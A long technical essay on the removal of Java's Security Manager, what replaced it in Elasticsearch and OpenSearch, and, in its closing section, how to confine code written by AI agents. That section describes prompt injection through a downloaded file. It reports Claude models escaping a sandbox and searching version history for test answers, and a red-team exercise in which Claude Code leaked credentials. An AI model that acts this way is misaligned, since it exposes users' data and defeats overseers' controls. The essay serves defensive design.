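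In *Impacts of the Java Security Manager Removal*, Eickstädt (2024) assessed 14 weaknesses relevant to Java servers from a later edition of the list. She concluded that the Security Manager seldom prevented a vulnerability but could, depending on the policy, reduce the damage from badly checked input, dangerous uploads and deserialization. She thought it did not help against injection attacks, because the policy would usually have to allow the commands that the attacker misused.

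She then looked at Log4Shell, a flaw in the popular logging library Log4j that became public in December 2021. An attacker who could get certain text into a log message could make the library download code from the attacker's server and run it. The makers of Elasticsearch said that the Security Manager protected recent versions of their search engine from this attack. According to Eickstädt, it blocked the attack by refusing the network connection.

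Eickstädt found five projects, including Elasticsearch, that used both Log4j and the Security Manager's sandbox, and none was vulnerable. Five projects are too few to show that the Security Manager was the reason, and only Elasticsearch officially credited it. Eickstädt is also inconsistent about Lucene, a search library that still used the Security Manager at the time. She writes that Lucene did not use Log4j, but her table lists it as a Log4j user affected by Log4Shell. Elasticsearch is still an example of the protection that Java's designers had intended for non-malicious code, although a firewall that blocked the outgoing connection would also have stopped the download.

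### Protecting honest code with a generated policy

OpenJDK's third argument was that almost nobody protected honest code in this way, because writing policies was too difficult. Peter Firmstone, an Australian developer who had used the Security Manager for years, agreed that nobody could reasonably write a policy by hand. In his view the real mistakes were the lack of tools and the common advice to grant `AllPermission` to trusted code. Firmstone, in *Why JEP 411 Will Have a Negative Impact on Java Security*, recommends a different procedure:

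1. Run the application with a special Security Manager that records every permission the code needs while a user performs his normal tasks.
2. Read the resulting policy and delete anything suspicious, such as a library's permission to connect to an unknown address.
3. Run the application again with the ordinary Security Manager, and check that users can do their own tasks but not those of others.

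Firmstone wrote in a longer article in June 2021 that he had worked this way for four years. A program of 250,000 lines needed a policy of about 1,000 lines, which a person could review. But like trial and error, such a recording misses permissions that the program didn't need during the test.

Pressler objected in Inside Java that the required permissions depend on the internal details of the application and all its libraries, so developers have to derive and review them again after every update. Firmstone himself advised keeping a separate policy file for each Java release. A tool can easily record the permissions again, but someone still has to decide whether each new permission is legitimate.

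Pressler also described a problem that better policy tools could not fix. Modern servers often split a request into small tasks and pass them between threads. The stack of the thread that runs a task doesn't show which code requested it, so developers have to save the security context and restore it each time. Java's common pool, a set of threads shared by the whole program, already supported the Security Manager poorly, because setting up the right context for each task would have made the pool too slow.

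Firmstone disputed that the checks themselves had to be slow. He said that his own replacements for Java's policy code added less than 1% to running time, and that the original policy code, not the stack search, had caused the slowdown. He gave no benchmark for this figure. Mullan (2021), in *New candidate JEP*, recalled asking Firmstone several years earlier to donate the improvements, but said that for some reason this had not happened.

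The two sides also disagreed about who should have to show how widely the Security Manager was used. In September 2021 James Doyle wrote to OpenJDK on behalf of an organisation that ran Java servers under compliance oversight. Its policies listed the files, machines and ports each application needed. Doyle asked whether anyone had measured the "low adoption" cited in JEP 411. Mullan (2021) replied that OpenJDK did not intend to replace the policy system, and that applications would have to decide for themselves which operations to block.

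Firmstone argued that companies, governments and armed forces seldom discuss their security arrangements in public, and asked OpenJDK to collect evidence from them for at least twelve months. Pressler replied on the mailing list that evidence of thousands of companies relying on the Security Manager might delay the proposal. Without such evidence, he advised Firmstone to suggest feasible alternatives to the Security Manager's most important parts. Firmstone was right that private users are hard to count, but this also made it hard for him to show that there were many.

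### The cost of maintaining the checks

Firmstone did not deny that the Security Manager was expensive. In 2021 OpenJDK mentioned only dozens of permissions and hundreds of checks, but Mullan and Buckley published more detailed figures in 2024:

| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| Methods that had to check permissions | Over 1,000 |
| Methods that had to raise their own privileges | Over 1,200 |
| Tests written for the Security Manager since Java 1.0 | About 4,000 |
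| Lines of code to delete, including tests | Over 50,000 |

The Security Manager's checks had spread from the eight packages of Java 1.0 to 73. OpenJDK's core library developers reviewed every change to any method that contained a check, and they had to design and audit every new library function assuming that someone might turn the Security Manager on. A careless change to one of the 1,200 methods that raised their privileges could create a confused deputy. Many tests checked that old sandbox escapes no longer worked, although Java had stopped running the applets that used them.

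Alan Bateman, another Oracle developer, wrote in *JEP411* (2021) that the security architecture had been "an albatross around our necks for years" and that JEP 411 was the first step in getting the JDK out of "the sandboxing and policy enforcement business".

These figures measure how much code was involved, not how many hours were spent maintaining it. Firmstone objected that removal would shift the work to the applications that needed the protection, each of which would have to build its own. Whether that increases the total work depends on the number of such applications. If there are only a handful, building their own protection takes less work than having OpenJDK check every new library function for them. But if Firmstone's hidden users are numerous, many teams will have to solve the same difficult problem separately.

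### How permitted operations combine

OpenJDK warned that permitted operations can combine into an operation that should require a stronger permission, so reviewers could not consider each permission separately. JEP 411 contains no example, but the document editor can illustrate the problem.

Suppose the policy lets the spelling checker write to `/opt/editor/plugins` so that it can install its own updates. The translator is in the same directory, and the policy recognises it by its location alone. It may read the user's documents and connect to a server. The spelling checker can then do the following:

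1. It writes a new file over `translate.jar`, which its file permission allows.
2. The user restarts the editor, which loads its plug-ins as usual.
3. The runtime finds the rule for `translate.jar` and gives the new code the translator's permissions.

The new code can read the tax return and send it to the translator's server, which the spelling checker could not have done directly. Every check is correct under the policy, so the fault lies in combining a writable directory with a rule that grants permissions to files based on their location.

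A reviewer therefore has to compare permissions with each other as well as with the operations they protect. Forty permissions form 780 pairs, and some dangerous combinations involve three or more permissions. A new library function can also make a harmless combination dangerous, which helps explain why OpenJDK had to audit every addition. The problem also occurs outside Java. A program in a container can do similar damage if it is allowed to write to a directory from which a more powerful program loads code.

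### Limits that a container cannot express

OpenJDK's final argument was that containers, virtual machines and the operating system protect applications better. Pressler added that they also restrict native code. The argument is strong for the dictionary server, because the whole program needs only a few files and network connections. The objections came mainly from people who had to restrict one part of a program.

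Chapman Flack maintained PL/Java, which lets users of the PostgreSQL database write Java functions that run inside the database's process. In PostgreSQL, languages of this kind are supposed to keep such functions away from the server's files. Flack told OpenJDK's mailing list that operating-system controls were too coarse, because the database itself, like the document editor, has to use files and network connections.

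Flack also explained why he needed stack inspection. Early versions of PL/Java used a simpler Security Manager that refused file access without examining the whole stack. It failed when harmless code printed a date, because Java had to read a time-zone file, and when code opened an encrypted connection, because Java had to read random numbers from `/dev/random`. Examining the whole stack solved both problems. In Flack's view, the `doPrivileged` calls in Java's library recorded which file operations belonged to Java itself and which came from the application, information that only the library's developers had.

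Flack asked OpenJDK to keep at least this record for files. He suggested that a label in the code, a lightweight mark on the current thread, or separate methods for the library's own file operations might be enough. Pressler replied by asking whether Flack wanted to contain hostile functions or only to prevent accidental interference, and whether a "shallow" sandbox would do. He did not take up Flack's suggestions.

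In his article, Pressler had distinguished sandboxes by where they check an operation. When the spelling checker asks for the time, they behave differently:

| Type of sandbox | Where it checks | What happens to the time-zone file |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | At the plug-in's own calls into the library | The plug-in may call the date library but not the file classes |
| Simple deep | Where the program finally opens the file | Either all code in the program can open it or none can |
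| Path-dependent deep, such as the Security Manager | Where the program finally opens the file, taking all the callers into account | The date library can open it for the plug-in, but the plug-in cannot open it directly |

Pressler considered a shallow sandbox better for plug-ins, which often need only a few library functions. He suggested building one with a class loader that withholds dangerous classes and rewrites the plug-in's remaining calls to go to substitutes that refuse them or check their arguments. This is close to the name space management that Wallach and colleagues had tried in 1997. Pressler's approach allows Flack's users to print a date, but someone has to examine every library function available to the plug-in to find those that could open a file on its behalf.

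Pressler told Flack that his design was only an inspiration and did not fully isolate a plug-in, because it allowed reflection. Firmstone wrote on OpenJDK's mailing list that closing this gap would mean blocking access to `java.lang.Class`, which describes other classes, and he considered that far too restrictive. The developer who ran students' programs had read Pressler's article and still expected to need a separate mechanism for each kind of operation, which he considered inelegant and error-prone.

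Pressler accepted that Java users had such needs, but considered restricting plug-ins "too narrow and too rare" a use to justify the effort of maintaining the Security Manager. He also said that a policy listing everything a plug-in may do severely limits the libraries the plug-in can use, since a library may need harmless files of its own. These are good reasons for OpenJDK to stop maintaining the system, but they don't show that a container could do what Flack needed.

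In *How to remove the SecurityManager*, a mailing-list discussion, Firmstone agreed that sandboxing was a bad idea but explained that he used permissions for authorization, that is, deciding what each user may do. His software granted some permissions only after a user had proved their identity over an encrypted connection. A container around the whole process cannot distinguish between the program's users.

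He compared OpenJDK's plan to a castle with a moat and no defences inside. An attacker who takes over one library in a server may be able to use the passwords and private keys that other parts of the server need. Pressler recommended Flight Recorder, Java's built-in event log, to detect suspicious activity, but conceded that it did not yet record many of the relevant events, such as new network connections. Firmstone replied that Flight Recorder could observe an attack but not prevent it.

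The campaign website *Discuss JEP 411* made a similar point about capabilities that most programs never use, such as compiling new code while they run. A container can block the network, but it generally cannot stop a program from loading more code into its own memory. The campaigners objected most strongly to the lack of a replacement. OpenJDK had said that providing one was not a goal, though it promised to consider narrower substitutes, such as a way to stop plug-ins from shutting down an application.

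### The alternatives OpenJDK rejected

JEP 411 considers three ways to keep some form of the Security Manager. One was to drop policy files but keep the checks, so that applications could install their own Security Managers to record or refuse operations. Mullan added this option in May after developers discussed it on the mailing list. OpenJDK rejected it because developers who only wanted to monitor a program would have had to learn the complicated rules of permission checking, and because OpenJDK would have had to decide which checks were worth keeping.

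OpenJDK called it impractical to improve the Security Manager instead. It specifically dismissed turning the system on for everyone with `AllPermission` and logging every check to encourage developers to take it more seriously. Firmstone proposed almost the opposite of JEP 411. He wanted Java to warn users when the Security Manager was off or a policy contained `AllPermission`, and OpenJDK to supply a tool to generate policies.

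OpenJDK could also have kept the Security Manager but stopped improving it. This would have saved little work, because every new library function would still have needed the right checks. Without them, the sandbox would have become less secure with each release. OpenJDK wrote that, after decades of very little use, it was no longer willing to maintain the Security Manager.

As a compromise, Firmstone proposed that Java's permission checks call a small interface and that outside developers supply the code that made the decisions. OpenJDK could then delete its own slow policy code. But the library would have kept its permission checks, and Firmstone also wanted to keep the classes that track permissions across threads, so most of the work OpenJDK complained about would have remained. Flack's request was more modest, covering only file operations in code he described as largely mature.

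OpenJDK's compatibility review, *Implement JEP 411*, rated the risk of the deprecation as low, noting that the Security Manager would still work fully in Java 17. Mullan expected Java 17 or earlier versions to support it for at least another five to ten years. Firmstone said he would not upgrade beyond Java 17 unless a later long-term support version had a fully working Security Manager or a proven replacement.

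## Disabling the Security Manager, and what its users did instead

OpenJDK took three and a half years to go from warning about the Security Manager to disabling it. There had always been two ways to turn it on. A user could add an option to the command that started the program, or the program could call `System.setSecurityManager` while it ran. OpenJDK closed the second way first:

| JDK version | Option on the command line | Call to `setSecurityManager` |
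|---|---|---|
| 17 | Works, with a warning | Works, with a warning |
| 18 to 23 | Works, with a warning | Fails, unless the user started the program with the setting `allow` |
| 24 and later | The program doesn't start | Always fails |

OpenJDK's *Release Note* for JDK 17 describes warnings that appeared when a program ran. OpenJDK also marked eight classes and two methods as deprecated for removal, so developers saw warnings when they compiled code that used them.

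From JDK 24 on, the runtime prints an error and exits if any setting would enable or allow a Security Manager. Mullan and Buckley acknowledged that a program's failure to start can disrupt other systems and a company's business, but they followed the JDK's usual practice of rejecting options for removed features so that nobody runs Java with misleading settings. If the dictionary server's start script still contains the old option, the server fails at its first start after the upgrade. If the runtime ignored the option instead, the server would start without the protection its administrator had asked for.

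The change went into the JDK's source code on 12 November 2024. *Integrated* (Mullan, 2024) lists 62,597 deleted lines and 2,475 new ones across 1,889 files. About 95% of the changes were to tests and the library's written specification, so the total is a poor measure of the size of the enforcement code. The deletions included the native code that searched the stack for privileged frames.

### Why the remaining checks always refuse

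OpenJDK kept the Security Manager's classes for the time being, because older libraries still refer to them. It therefore had to decide what their methods should do when there was no policy to consult. The answer depends on how a library asks:

```java
// Skips the check, because getSecurityManager() returns null
SecurityManager sm = System.getSecurityManager();
if (sm != null) {
    sm.checkDelete(file);
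}

// Always throws an exception
AccessController.checkPermission(new FilePermission(file, "delete"));
```

Most libraries that support the Security Manager use the first form, and they now behave as they always did when it was not enabled. So does `doPrivileged`, which runs the action it receives because there is no longer a stack search for it to end.

The second form directly checks whether the code on the stack may delete the file. Mullan and Buckley could have made this check always succeed, which would have kept more programs running. They rejected that because an application could then do things its policy used to forbid, without any warning to its maintainer. Microsoft had made the opposite choice in .NET Core, where old demands succeed and the deletion goes ahead.

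The refusals break libraries that built their own permission systems on Java's security classes. A library that calls `AccessController.checkPermission` to enforce its own rules now gets an exception every time, and one that installs its own policy fails when it calls `Policy.setPolicy`. Programs also can no longer retrieve an object from Sun's `GuardedObject` if a permission guards it, because `Permission.checkGuard` always throws an exception. Mullan and Buckley expected this to affect very few libraries.

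Three methods named `checkAccess`, which used to protect threads, thread groups and logging settings, now do nothing instead of denying access. OpenJDK's *Implement JEP 486* explains that these methods had always returned normally when there was no Security Manager, so callers used them without checking whether one was present.

### Code that broke without using the sandbox

A larger group of programs had to change because of `Subject.getSubject`, a method that identifies the user the current code is acting for. It belongs to Java's login library and has nothing to do with the sandbox, but its signature uses one of the deprecated classes. In JDK 24 it always throws an exception. Its replacement, `Subject.current`, has existed only since JDK 18.

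This was awkward for libraries that had to run on both old and new versions of Java. Apache Kafka's *KIP 1006 Remove SecurityManager Support* describes the problem for Kafka, which passes streams of messages between programs. Kafka 4.0 had to support Java 17, which lacks the replacement, so its developers needed code for both methods. They also hoped to remove Kafka's support for the Security Manager before Java did, so that users could move to a new Java version without special preparation.

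Applications that had used the Security Manager could lose other protections besides the stricter XML mode. Java had rejected ambiguous program names when an application tried to start another program, but without a Security Manager it accepts them unless the developer changes a setting. OpenJDK strongly recommends making that change. Java had also cached network addresses indefinitely under a Security Manager, and now keeps them for 30 seconds by default. An attacker who controls a name server can exploit a program that looks up the same name twice by returning different addresses, as in the attack that Dean and colleagues demonstrated on applets.

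A few old features disappeared because only the sandbox had made them reasonably safe. RMI, Java's system for calling objects in another process, could download classes from the other side, but only with a Security Manager in place. OpenJDK removed the download mechanism in JDK 24. Developers can still write their own, but nothing in Java would restrict the code it downloads.

### What is left in JDK 27

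JDK 25 extended the deprecation to the permission classes. OpenJDK's *Deprecate core library permission classes for removal* covers classes such as `FilePermission`, while OpenJDK's *Deprecate security permission classes for removal* covers classes such as `SSLPermission`. A program can still create and compare these objects, but the compiler now warns the developer. OpenJDK's *Deprecate URL::getPermission method and networking permission classes for removal* also marks for removal some networking methods that report which permission a connection would need.

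OpenJDK's *Class SecurityManager*, the documentation for a build of JDK 26, still lists the class with all its check methods, each of which now ignores its arguments and throws an exception. The documentation offers a substitute only for the method that returned the classes on the call stack. That substitute is `StackWalker`, a newer class unrelated to permissions.

These classes are very probably still in JDK 27, the newest release, and still have no effect. The final feature list in InfoQ (2026) contains no proposal to remove them. OpenJDK can remove things without a proposal, and HappyCoders describes one such removal in JDK 27, of an interface for plugging in other compilers. But its selection of smaller changes doesn't mention the Security Manager either.

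### Whether anyone minded

Mullan and Buckley wrote that the deprecation "had hardly any impact", and Inside Java (2024) similarly cited the near absence of feedback from Java users. They pointed to the lack of discussion about the warnings and to four projects that had dropped support for the Security Manager since JDK 17, namely the database Derby, the build tool Ant, the bug finder SpotBugs and the web server Tomcat. Jakarta EE no longer required business applications to support it.

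Those decisions are weaker evidence than they look, since the maintainers knew that OpenJDK intended to remove the Security Manager. Maintainers in this position would drop support whether or not their users still wanted it. Kafka's developers were openly preparing for the removal, as were those of JavaFX, a library for graphical programs. OpenJDK's *Remove support for security manager from JavaFX* gives the coming shutdown as the reason for the JavaFX plan. But none of these projects fought to keep the Security Manager, and Mullan and Buckley knew of no new project that had adopted it.

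Some users objected, but they usually asked for something much smaller than the Security Manager. In a response to OpenJDK's 2021 proposal, the NetBeans developers said they wanted replacements for their uses of the class before OpenJDK removed it. One use was stopping unfamiliar libraries from calling `System.exit`, which ends the whole process. OpenJDK had a bug tracker entry for this, but no proposed design.

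The same request came up again when Mullan and Buckley's proposal became an official candidate in September 2024. Lothar Kimmeringer wrote that he had spent years looking for a way to replace two checks, one on ending the program and one on starting other programs. For the second, he had found only advice to use the operating system. That would have tied his company's application to particular operating systems, which the company had chosen Java twenty years earlier to avoid. Alan Bateman replied that an agent could intercept both kinds of call.

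Loïc Mathieu went further and sketched a design. In slightly simplified form, it looked like this:

```java
try (SecurityScope.allowNewThread(false)
                  .allowNewProcesses(false)
                  .canExitVM(false)
                  .allowFileAccess(file -> file.startsWith(workingDir))) {
    plugin.run();
}
```

The restrictions would apply only while the block ran. The editor's developer could limit the spelling checker with a few lines of code next to the call that starts it, without a policy file or rules about where code comes from. Forbidding new threads would also remove the need to pass the restrictions on to them.

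Buckley (2024), in *JEP proposed to target JDK 24*, answered that OpenJDK regarded this as intercepting calls to the Java library, and referred Mathieu to the part of JEP 486 on that. The only call he named was `System.exit`, and he didn't discuss the rule about files, which is harder to provide. Mathieu's rule would stop Java's date library from reading its time-zone file unless the library could exempt its own reads. To support that exemption, OpenJDK would have to maintain much of the code it was trying to delete.

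Some people did speak up, and some of them were already running Java programs that depended on these checks, though a few messages can't show how many people had such needs. The evidence is stronger for the claim that few people cared about the full permission system than for the claim that nobody needed to confine a plug-in.

### Why OpenJDK declined to intercept calls

OpenJDK tried to design a replacement for these smaller uses. Mullan and Buckley report that its developers built and evaluated several prototypes of an interception mechanism. The developers gave up because people wanted to intercept too many different things and could not state precise requirements. Every method that an application could intercept would need a hook in the JDK, and the core library developers were unwilling to maintain an open-ended number of hooks forever.

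Their warning that malicious code can get around interception is fair for anyone trying to contain hostile plug-ins, but it is less relevant to NetBeans, whose developers were worried about accidents.

Users' requirements varied. NetBeans used its check partly to simulate the effect of ending a program without ending the process, Kimmeringer needed to control other programs, and Mathieu wanted a rule about file names. But `System.exit` came up repeatedly. OpenJDK could have provided a hook for that call alone, but it preferred to show developers how to intercept the call themselves.

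### An agent that removes calls to System.exit

An agent is a Java program that can change another program's code as it loads. The example in JEP 486, which Oracle repeats in its guide for JDK 24, works as follows:

1. The user adds the agent to the command that starts the application. The runtime calls the agent's `premain` method before the application's own `main` method.
2. The agent registers a transformer, a function that receives the bytecode of each class before the program can use it.
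3. If the class belongs to the Java platform, the transformer leaves it alone.
4. Otherwise it looks through every method for an instruction that calls `System.exit`.
5. It replaces each such instruction with instructions that throw an exception, and hands the new bytecode to the runtime.

If the spelling checker contains the first line below, the program runs as though its author had written the second:

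```java
System.exit(0);

throw new RuntimeException("System.exit not allowed");
```

The transformer rewrites each class once, so nothing has to search the stack while the program runs. It doesn't distinguish between callers, however. The example rewrites the editor's own classes along with the plug-in's, so the editor could no longer shut itself down by calling `System.exit`. A developer could avoid this by adding a condition based on the class loader and protection domain, which the transformer receives for each class.

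The example is easy to bypass. A plug-in can call `Runtime.getRuntime().exit(0)`, which has the same effect. It can also find the `exit` method through reflection, in which case its bytecode contains no direct call to `System.exit`. The agent therefore protects against carelessness, as Mullan and Buckley intended. It addresses Kimmeringer's question about starting programs in the same limited way, and it does not give Mathieu a rule about files.

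### Elasticsearch checks the immediate caller

The search engines Elasticsearch and OpenSearch needed more than this, because both run plug-ins inside the server's process and had shipped policies for the Security Manager. OpenSearch began in 2021 as a copy of Elasticsearch's code. In 2025 each project introduced its own agent, and they made opposite decisions about the call stack.

Both agents rewrite the JDK's methods instead of the code that calls them. When the server starts, they insert a check at the beginning of methods that open files or network connections. A plug-in that calls one of these methods through reflection still runs the check, because the check is now part of the method.

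Elasticsearch calls its permissions entitlements. A plug-in's author lists them in a short file, grouped by module, a named unit of Java code. If the spelling checker were an Elasticsearch plug-in, its file could look like this:

```yaml
org.example.spell:
  - files:
      - path: /opt/editor/dict
        mode: read
```

When the plug-in tries to open the tax return, the inserted check finds the class that called the JDK method. It looks up that class's module and throws an exception because the file is outside the permitted directory. It doesn't examine any earlier callers. If the direct caller belongs to the Java platform, the check allows the operation, so the date library can read its time-zone file on the plug-in's behalf.

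This makes policies much easier to write, because callers no longer need the permissions of the libraries they use. If a library needs network permission to report crashes, the plug-in that calls it doesn't need that permission too. Developers also no longer have to decide where to put `doPrivileged`.

In exchange, Elasticsearch gave up the main defence against confused deputies. If the spelling checker asks the server to save a log under the name of the tax return, only the server's permissions are checked, and the server is allowed to write that file, so the request succeeds. LinkDemand had the same weakness in .NET, and so did the shortcuts that Holzinger, Hermann and colleagues wanted to remove from Java's library.

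Trusting Java's own classes creates a second risk. If Elasticsearch's developers overlook a public JDK method that opens a file, any plug-in can use that method without a check, because the call that finally opens the file comes from the JDK. To find such methods, the developers wrote one tool that scans the JDK for places that call the Security Manager, and another that traces back from those places to the public methods that lead to them. This let them reuse the results of OpenJDK's decades of auditing, but only for methods that existed before OpenJDK deleted the checks. They have to decide for themselves which newer methods are dangerous.

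No entitlement lets a plug-in start another program. Elasticsearch also has the operating system block the system calls that start programs, through seccomp on Linux, as a defence against attackers who manage to run their own code in the server. The block still applies if an attacker gets past the Java checks.

### OpenSearch kept the stack search

OpenSearch's agent stays closer to the Security Manager. The check it inserts still requires every caller on the stack to have the permission, up to a call to `doPrivileged`. In the log example, the spelling checker is still on the stack, so the write fails unless the server makes it inside a `doPrivileged` call.

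OpenSearch plug-in authors could keep their existing policy files and `grant` rules. JDK 24 no longer reads such files, so OpenSearch had to supply its own code to read them. Plug-in authors still have to work out which permissions their libraries need and where to call `doPrivileged`.

The project saved effort by checking fewer operations. Its agent checks file access, network connections and attempts to end the process, but has no equivalent for many of the Security Manager's permissions, such as using reflection on private fields or creating class loaders. A malicious plug-in could use reflection to attack the checking code, so the agent is better suited to limiting the damage from a flaw in a non-malicious plug-in.

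For the rest, OpenSearch relies on limits from outside the process. On Linux systems that use systemd, which starts and supervises services, the systemd configuration for OpenSearch restricts which system calls the server can make and which directories it can write to. These limits also cover native code, but they apply to the server and all its plug-ins together. A company that runs OpenSearch without systemd has to set up its own limits.

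The two agents give different answers when a plug-in gets the server to act for it:

| What the spelling checker does | Security Manager | Elasticsearch | OpenSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the tax return itself | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Has the server overwrite it, with no call to `doPrivileged` | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| Starts a thread that runs only server code, which overwrites it | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |

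In the last case, Java 1.2 would have caught the plug-in through the snapshot of the parent thread's callers. JDK 24 no longer takes that snapshot when a program creates a thread, so an agent that looks only at the current stack can't tell who started the thread. OpenJDK expected developers to welcome the change, because the hidden reference to old security data had caused memory leaks that were hard to trace.

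Searching the stack from outside the JDK also becomes harder once Java's library loses its `doPrivileged` calls. Chapman Flack had valued these calls because they recorded which file operations were Java's own. Mullan left them in place when he disabled the Security Manager, but planned for OpenJDK's teams to delete them afterwards. Without them, a search that starts in the date library continues until it reaches the plug-in. Anyone who still wants to check the whole stack then has to list Java's harmless operations separately and update the list with each release.

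## Where to enforce limits on code written by AI agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions the model chooses. It is unrelated to the Java agents that Elasticsearch and OpenSearch use. Many AI agents work by writing and running short programs, so someone has to decide what those programs may access. Suppose the company behind the document editor adds such an agent. Ann asks it to merge the word lists in `/home/ann/words`, and it writes twenty lines of Python that read the files and save the combined list. If the editor runs that code inside its own process without limits, the code could also read Ann's tax return and send it anywhere.

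### Both old threats in one program

The agent's code could harm Ann in several ways. The model could make a mistake, such as deleting the old lists before it has saved the new one. It could follow hostile instructions in text it reads, which is known as prompt injection. For example, a word list Ann downloaded might contain a sentence telling the agent to upload her tax return. The model could also act against her wishes without any attacker. If it found the directory write-protected, it might look for a way around the protection to finish the job. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that its Claude models have done similar things, such as escaping a sandbox to complete a task and searching a project's version history for the answers to a coding test.

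Hostile text can also reach the agent through its own user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The prompt looked like routine instructions, but one step was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs.

OpenJDK distinguished malicious code from code with honest mistakes. Nobody can sort an agent's programs this way in advance, because the same agent may write a harmless program and then a hostile one after reading a file that contains malicious instructions. The evidence that Java and CAS relied on doesn't help either, because the agent's program has no publisher, and the same model writes both the harmless and hostile programs.

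Limits on agent code therefore need both the strong enforcement that applets required and the detailed policy that the dictionary server required. They must withstand a determined attacker and still permit tasks that nobody foresaw.

Better training makes hostile programs rarer. In a test of prompt injection, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5 to 6% of cases when they could adapt their attack 100 times. Anthropic concludes from such figures that training can't be the only defence.

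### Restricted interpreters inside the process

The tools most similar to the Security Manager are libraries that run generated code inside the application's own process. One comes with smolagents, a library for building agents from the AI company Hugging Face, which wrote its own Python interpreter instead of using the standard one. According to an early edition of Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, the interpreter lets a program import only modules on the developer's list, performs only predefined operations and stops after a set number of them. Hugging Face described it as "designed for security" but "not watertight". It gave a mild example of the remaining danger, in which a program allowed to use an image library fills the disk with pictures.

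Researchers soon found more serious flaws. NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that attackers could escape from the interpreter in version 1.14.0 through modules and functions it allowed, and then run any code on the host machine. The developer tools company GitLab reports that version 1.17.0 fixed the flaw. OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) describes a second escape, in which the attacker first uses prompt injection to make the agent write the malicious program. The security company Positive Technologies lists a third flaw, in a development version of 1.25.0.

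Hugging Face has since changed its description of the interpreter. In *Python code executors*, part of the documentation for version 1.26.0, the company states that the interpreter "is not a security sandbox" and directs developers with untrusted code to remote executors, which run the code in a container or virtual machine. It doesn't give a reason there, but the published escapes are a likely one.

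The JavaScript library vm2 has a longer record. It runs untrusted code in the same process as an application on Node.js, a runtime for JavaScript outside the browser, and uses a network of objects to intercept everything that passes between the two. The project was discontinued once before, with a notice on npm, the registry from which JavaScript developers install libraries, warning against using it in production because of critical security flaws. Its maintainer revived it in late 2025 (The Hacker News, 2026).

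The Hacker News' *vm2 Node.js Library Vulnerabilities Enable Sandbox Escape and Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) lists twelve more critical flaws in vm2, disclosed in May 2026, with severity scores between 9.1 and 10.0. One bypassed the fix for a 2023 flaw, much as attackers had revived old Java exploits after incomplete patches. GitLab's *Critical remote code execution in vm2, a widely used Node.js sandbox library* reports a further flaw, rated 10.0, that affected a configuration copied from vm2's own instructions. GitLab's researchers found it with automated AI tools, which suggests that such searches are becoming easier.

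GitLab lists tools that run AI-generated code as one use of such libraries, and it recommends containers or separate processes for truly untrusted code. The reports describe what attackers could do, not how often anyone has attacked an agent this way, but they are good evidence that in-language enforcement fails about as readily in Python and JavaScript as it did in Java.

### Permission flags for a whole program

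Deno, another JavaScript runtime, builds permissions into the runtime itself. A program has no access to files or the network unless the user grants it on the command line. If Ann's agent wrote its program in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, the editor could start it like this:

```
deno run --allow-read=/home/ann/words \
         --allow-write=/home/ann/words merge.ts
```

With these flags, a user can allow all reading and then deny it for one directory. Java policies could not subtract from a permission in this way.

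Deno also leaves out the defining feature of Java's system and CAS, the ability to give one library in a program fewer rights than another. According to Deno's *Security and permissions*, all code on the same thread has the same permissions. The runtime therefore doesn't need to search the stack, and developers have no `doPrivileged` calls to place. To restrict one part of a program, a developer has to move it to a worker, a separate thread with its own permissions.

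Two of Deno's permissions let a program get around all the others. A program allowed to start other programs can start one without any limits, and a program allowed to load native libraries can bypass the runtime's checks. Deno advises users to treat either permission as full access. It also warns that a program allowed to write to a directory and run a program stored there can replace that program before running it, which resembles the spelling checker's attack on the translator.

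Node.js has similar flags, but they are off by default. Node.js' *Permissions* compares the system to a seat belt, meant to keep trusted code from accessing files by accident, and states that malicious code can bypass it. Some of the documented gaps resemble ones in Java. For instance, a program that gives up its permission to read a directory can still use files it has already opened there. The runtime also follows symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, out of the permitted directories.

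The Node.js developers are still fixing the system. *Node2Shell*, a post by Dmytro on a hosting company's blog, reports that a recent security release corrected flaws in the file restrictions.

### Operating-system sandboxes around coding agents

Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both run on a programmer's machine and work largely by issuing shell commands. Both limit those commands through the operating system, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Every program that a command starts inherits the same limits, whatever language it is written in. This includes native code, which the Security Manager could block from loading but could not restrict once loaded.

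OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that Codex applies its sandbox automatically in the normal permission mode. Commands can then write only to the project's directory and temporary directories, and they have no network access. In Claude Code, the user has to turn the sandbox on. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that commands can then write only to the working directory, and that the user has to approve each new internet domain. Commands can still read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys, unless the user blocks those files. An agent working on Ann's word lists under these rules could read her tax return, and only the network limits would stop it from sending the contents away.

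Claude Code's sandbox also fails open by default. If the operating system lacks a required component, Claude Code displays a warning and runs commands without a sandbox. An administrator can change a setting so that Claude Code won't start in that case, just as JDK 24 won't start if someone tries to enable the Security Manager.

The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's own tools for reading and editing files run directly on the user's machine, as do servers that connect it to outside services. Claude Code checks its file tools against its own permission rules, so the program itself is again enforcing the limits. Users who want one boundary around everything have to run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

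OpenAI handles secrets more strictly when Codex runs on OpenAI's own servers. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, each task there has two phases. In the first, setup programs can use the network and any passwords they need to install software. OpenAI removes the passwords before the agent starts in the second phase, so code that the agent writes can't leak them. The agent works offline unless the user allows network access.

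Filtering network traffic by host name remains difficult. When a user lets Codex reach certain hosts, Codex looks up each host's address and blocks addresses inside the private network. OpenAI concedes that an attacker who controls a name server may still get around this check, as Dean and colleagues did with applets in 1996. Claude Code's filter relies on the host name that a program requests and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so Anthropic warns that a program may be able to reach a host that isn't on the list of allowed hosts.

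### What the makers promise

Microsoft no longer treats CAS as a security boundary and won't patch escapes from it. The makers of current tools state their own limits with varying bluntness:

| Tool | Where it enforces limits | What its maker concedes |
|---|---|---|
| smolagents' local executor | Interpreter inside the process | "It is not a security sandbox" |
| vm2 | Library inside the process | It "should not be your only line of defense" |
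| Node.js permissions | Runtime | No "security guarantees in the presence of malicious code" |
| Deno permissions | Runtime | Untrusted code needs "more than one layer of defense" |
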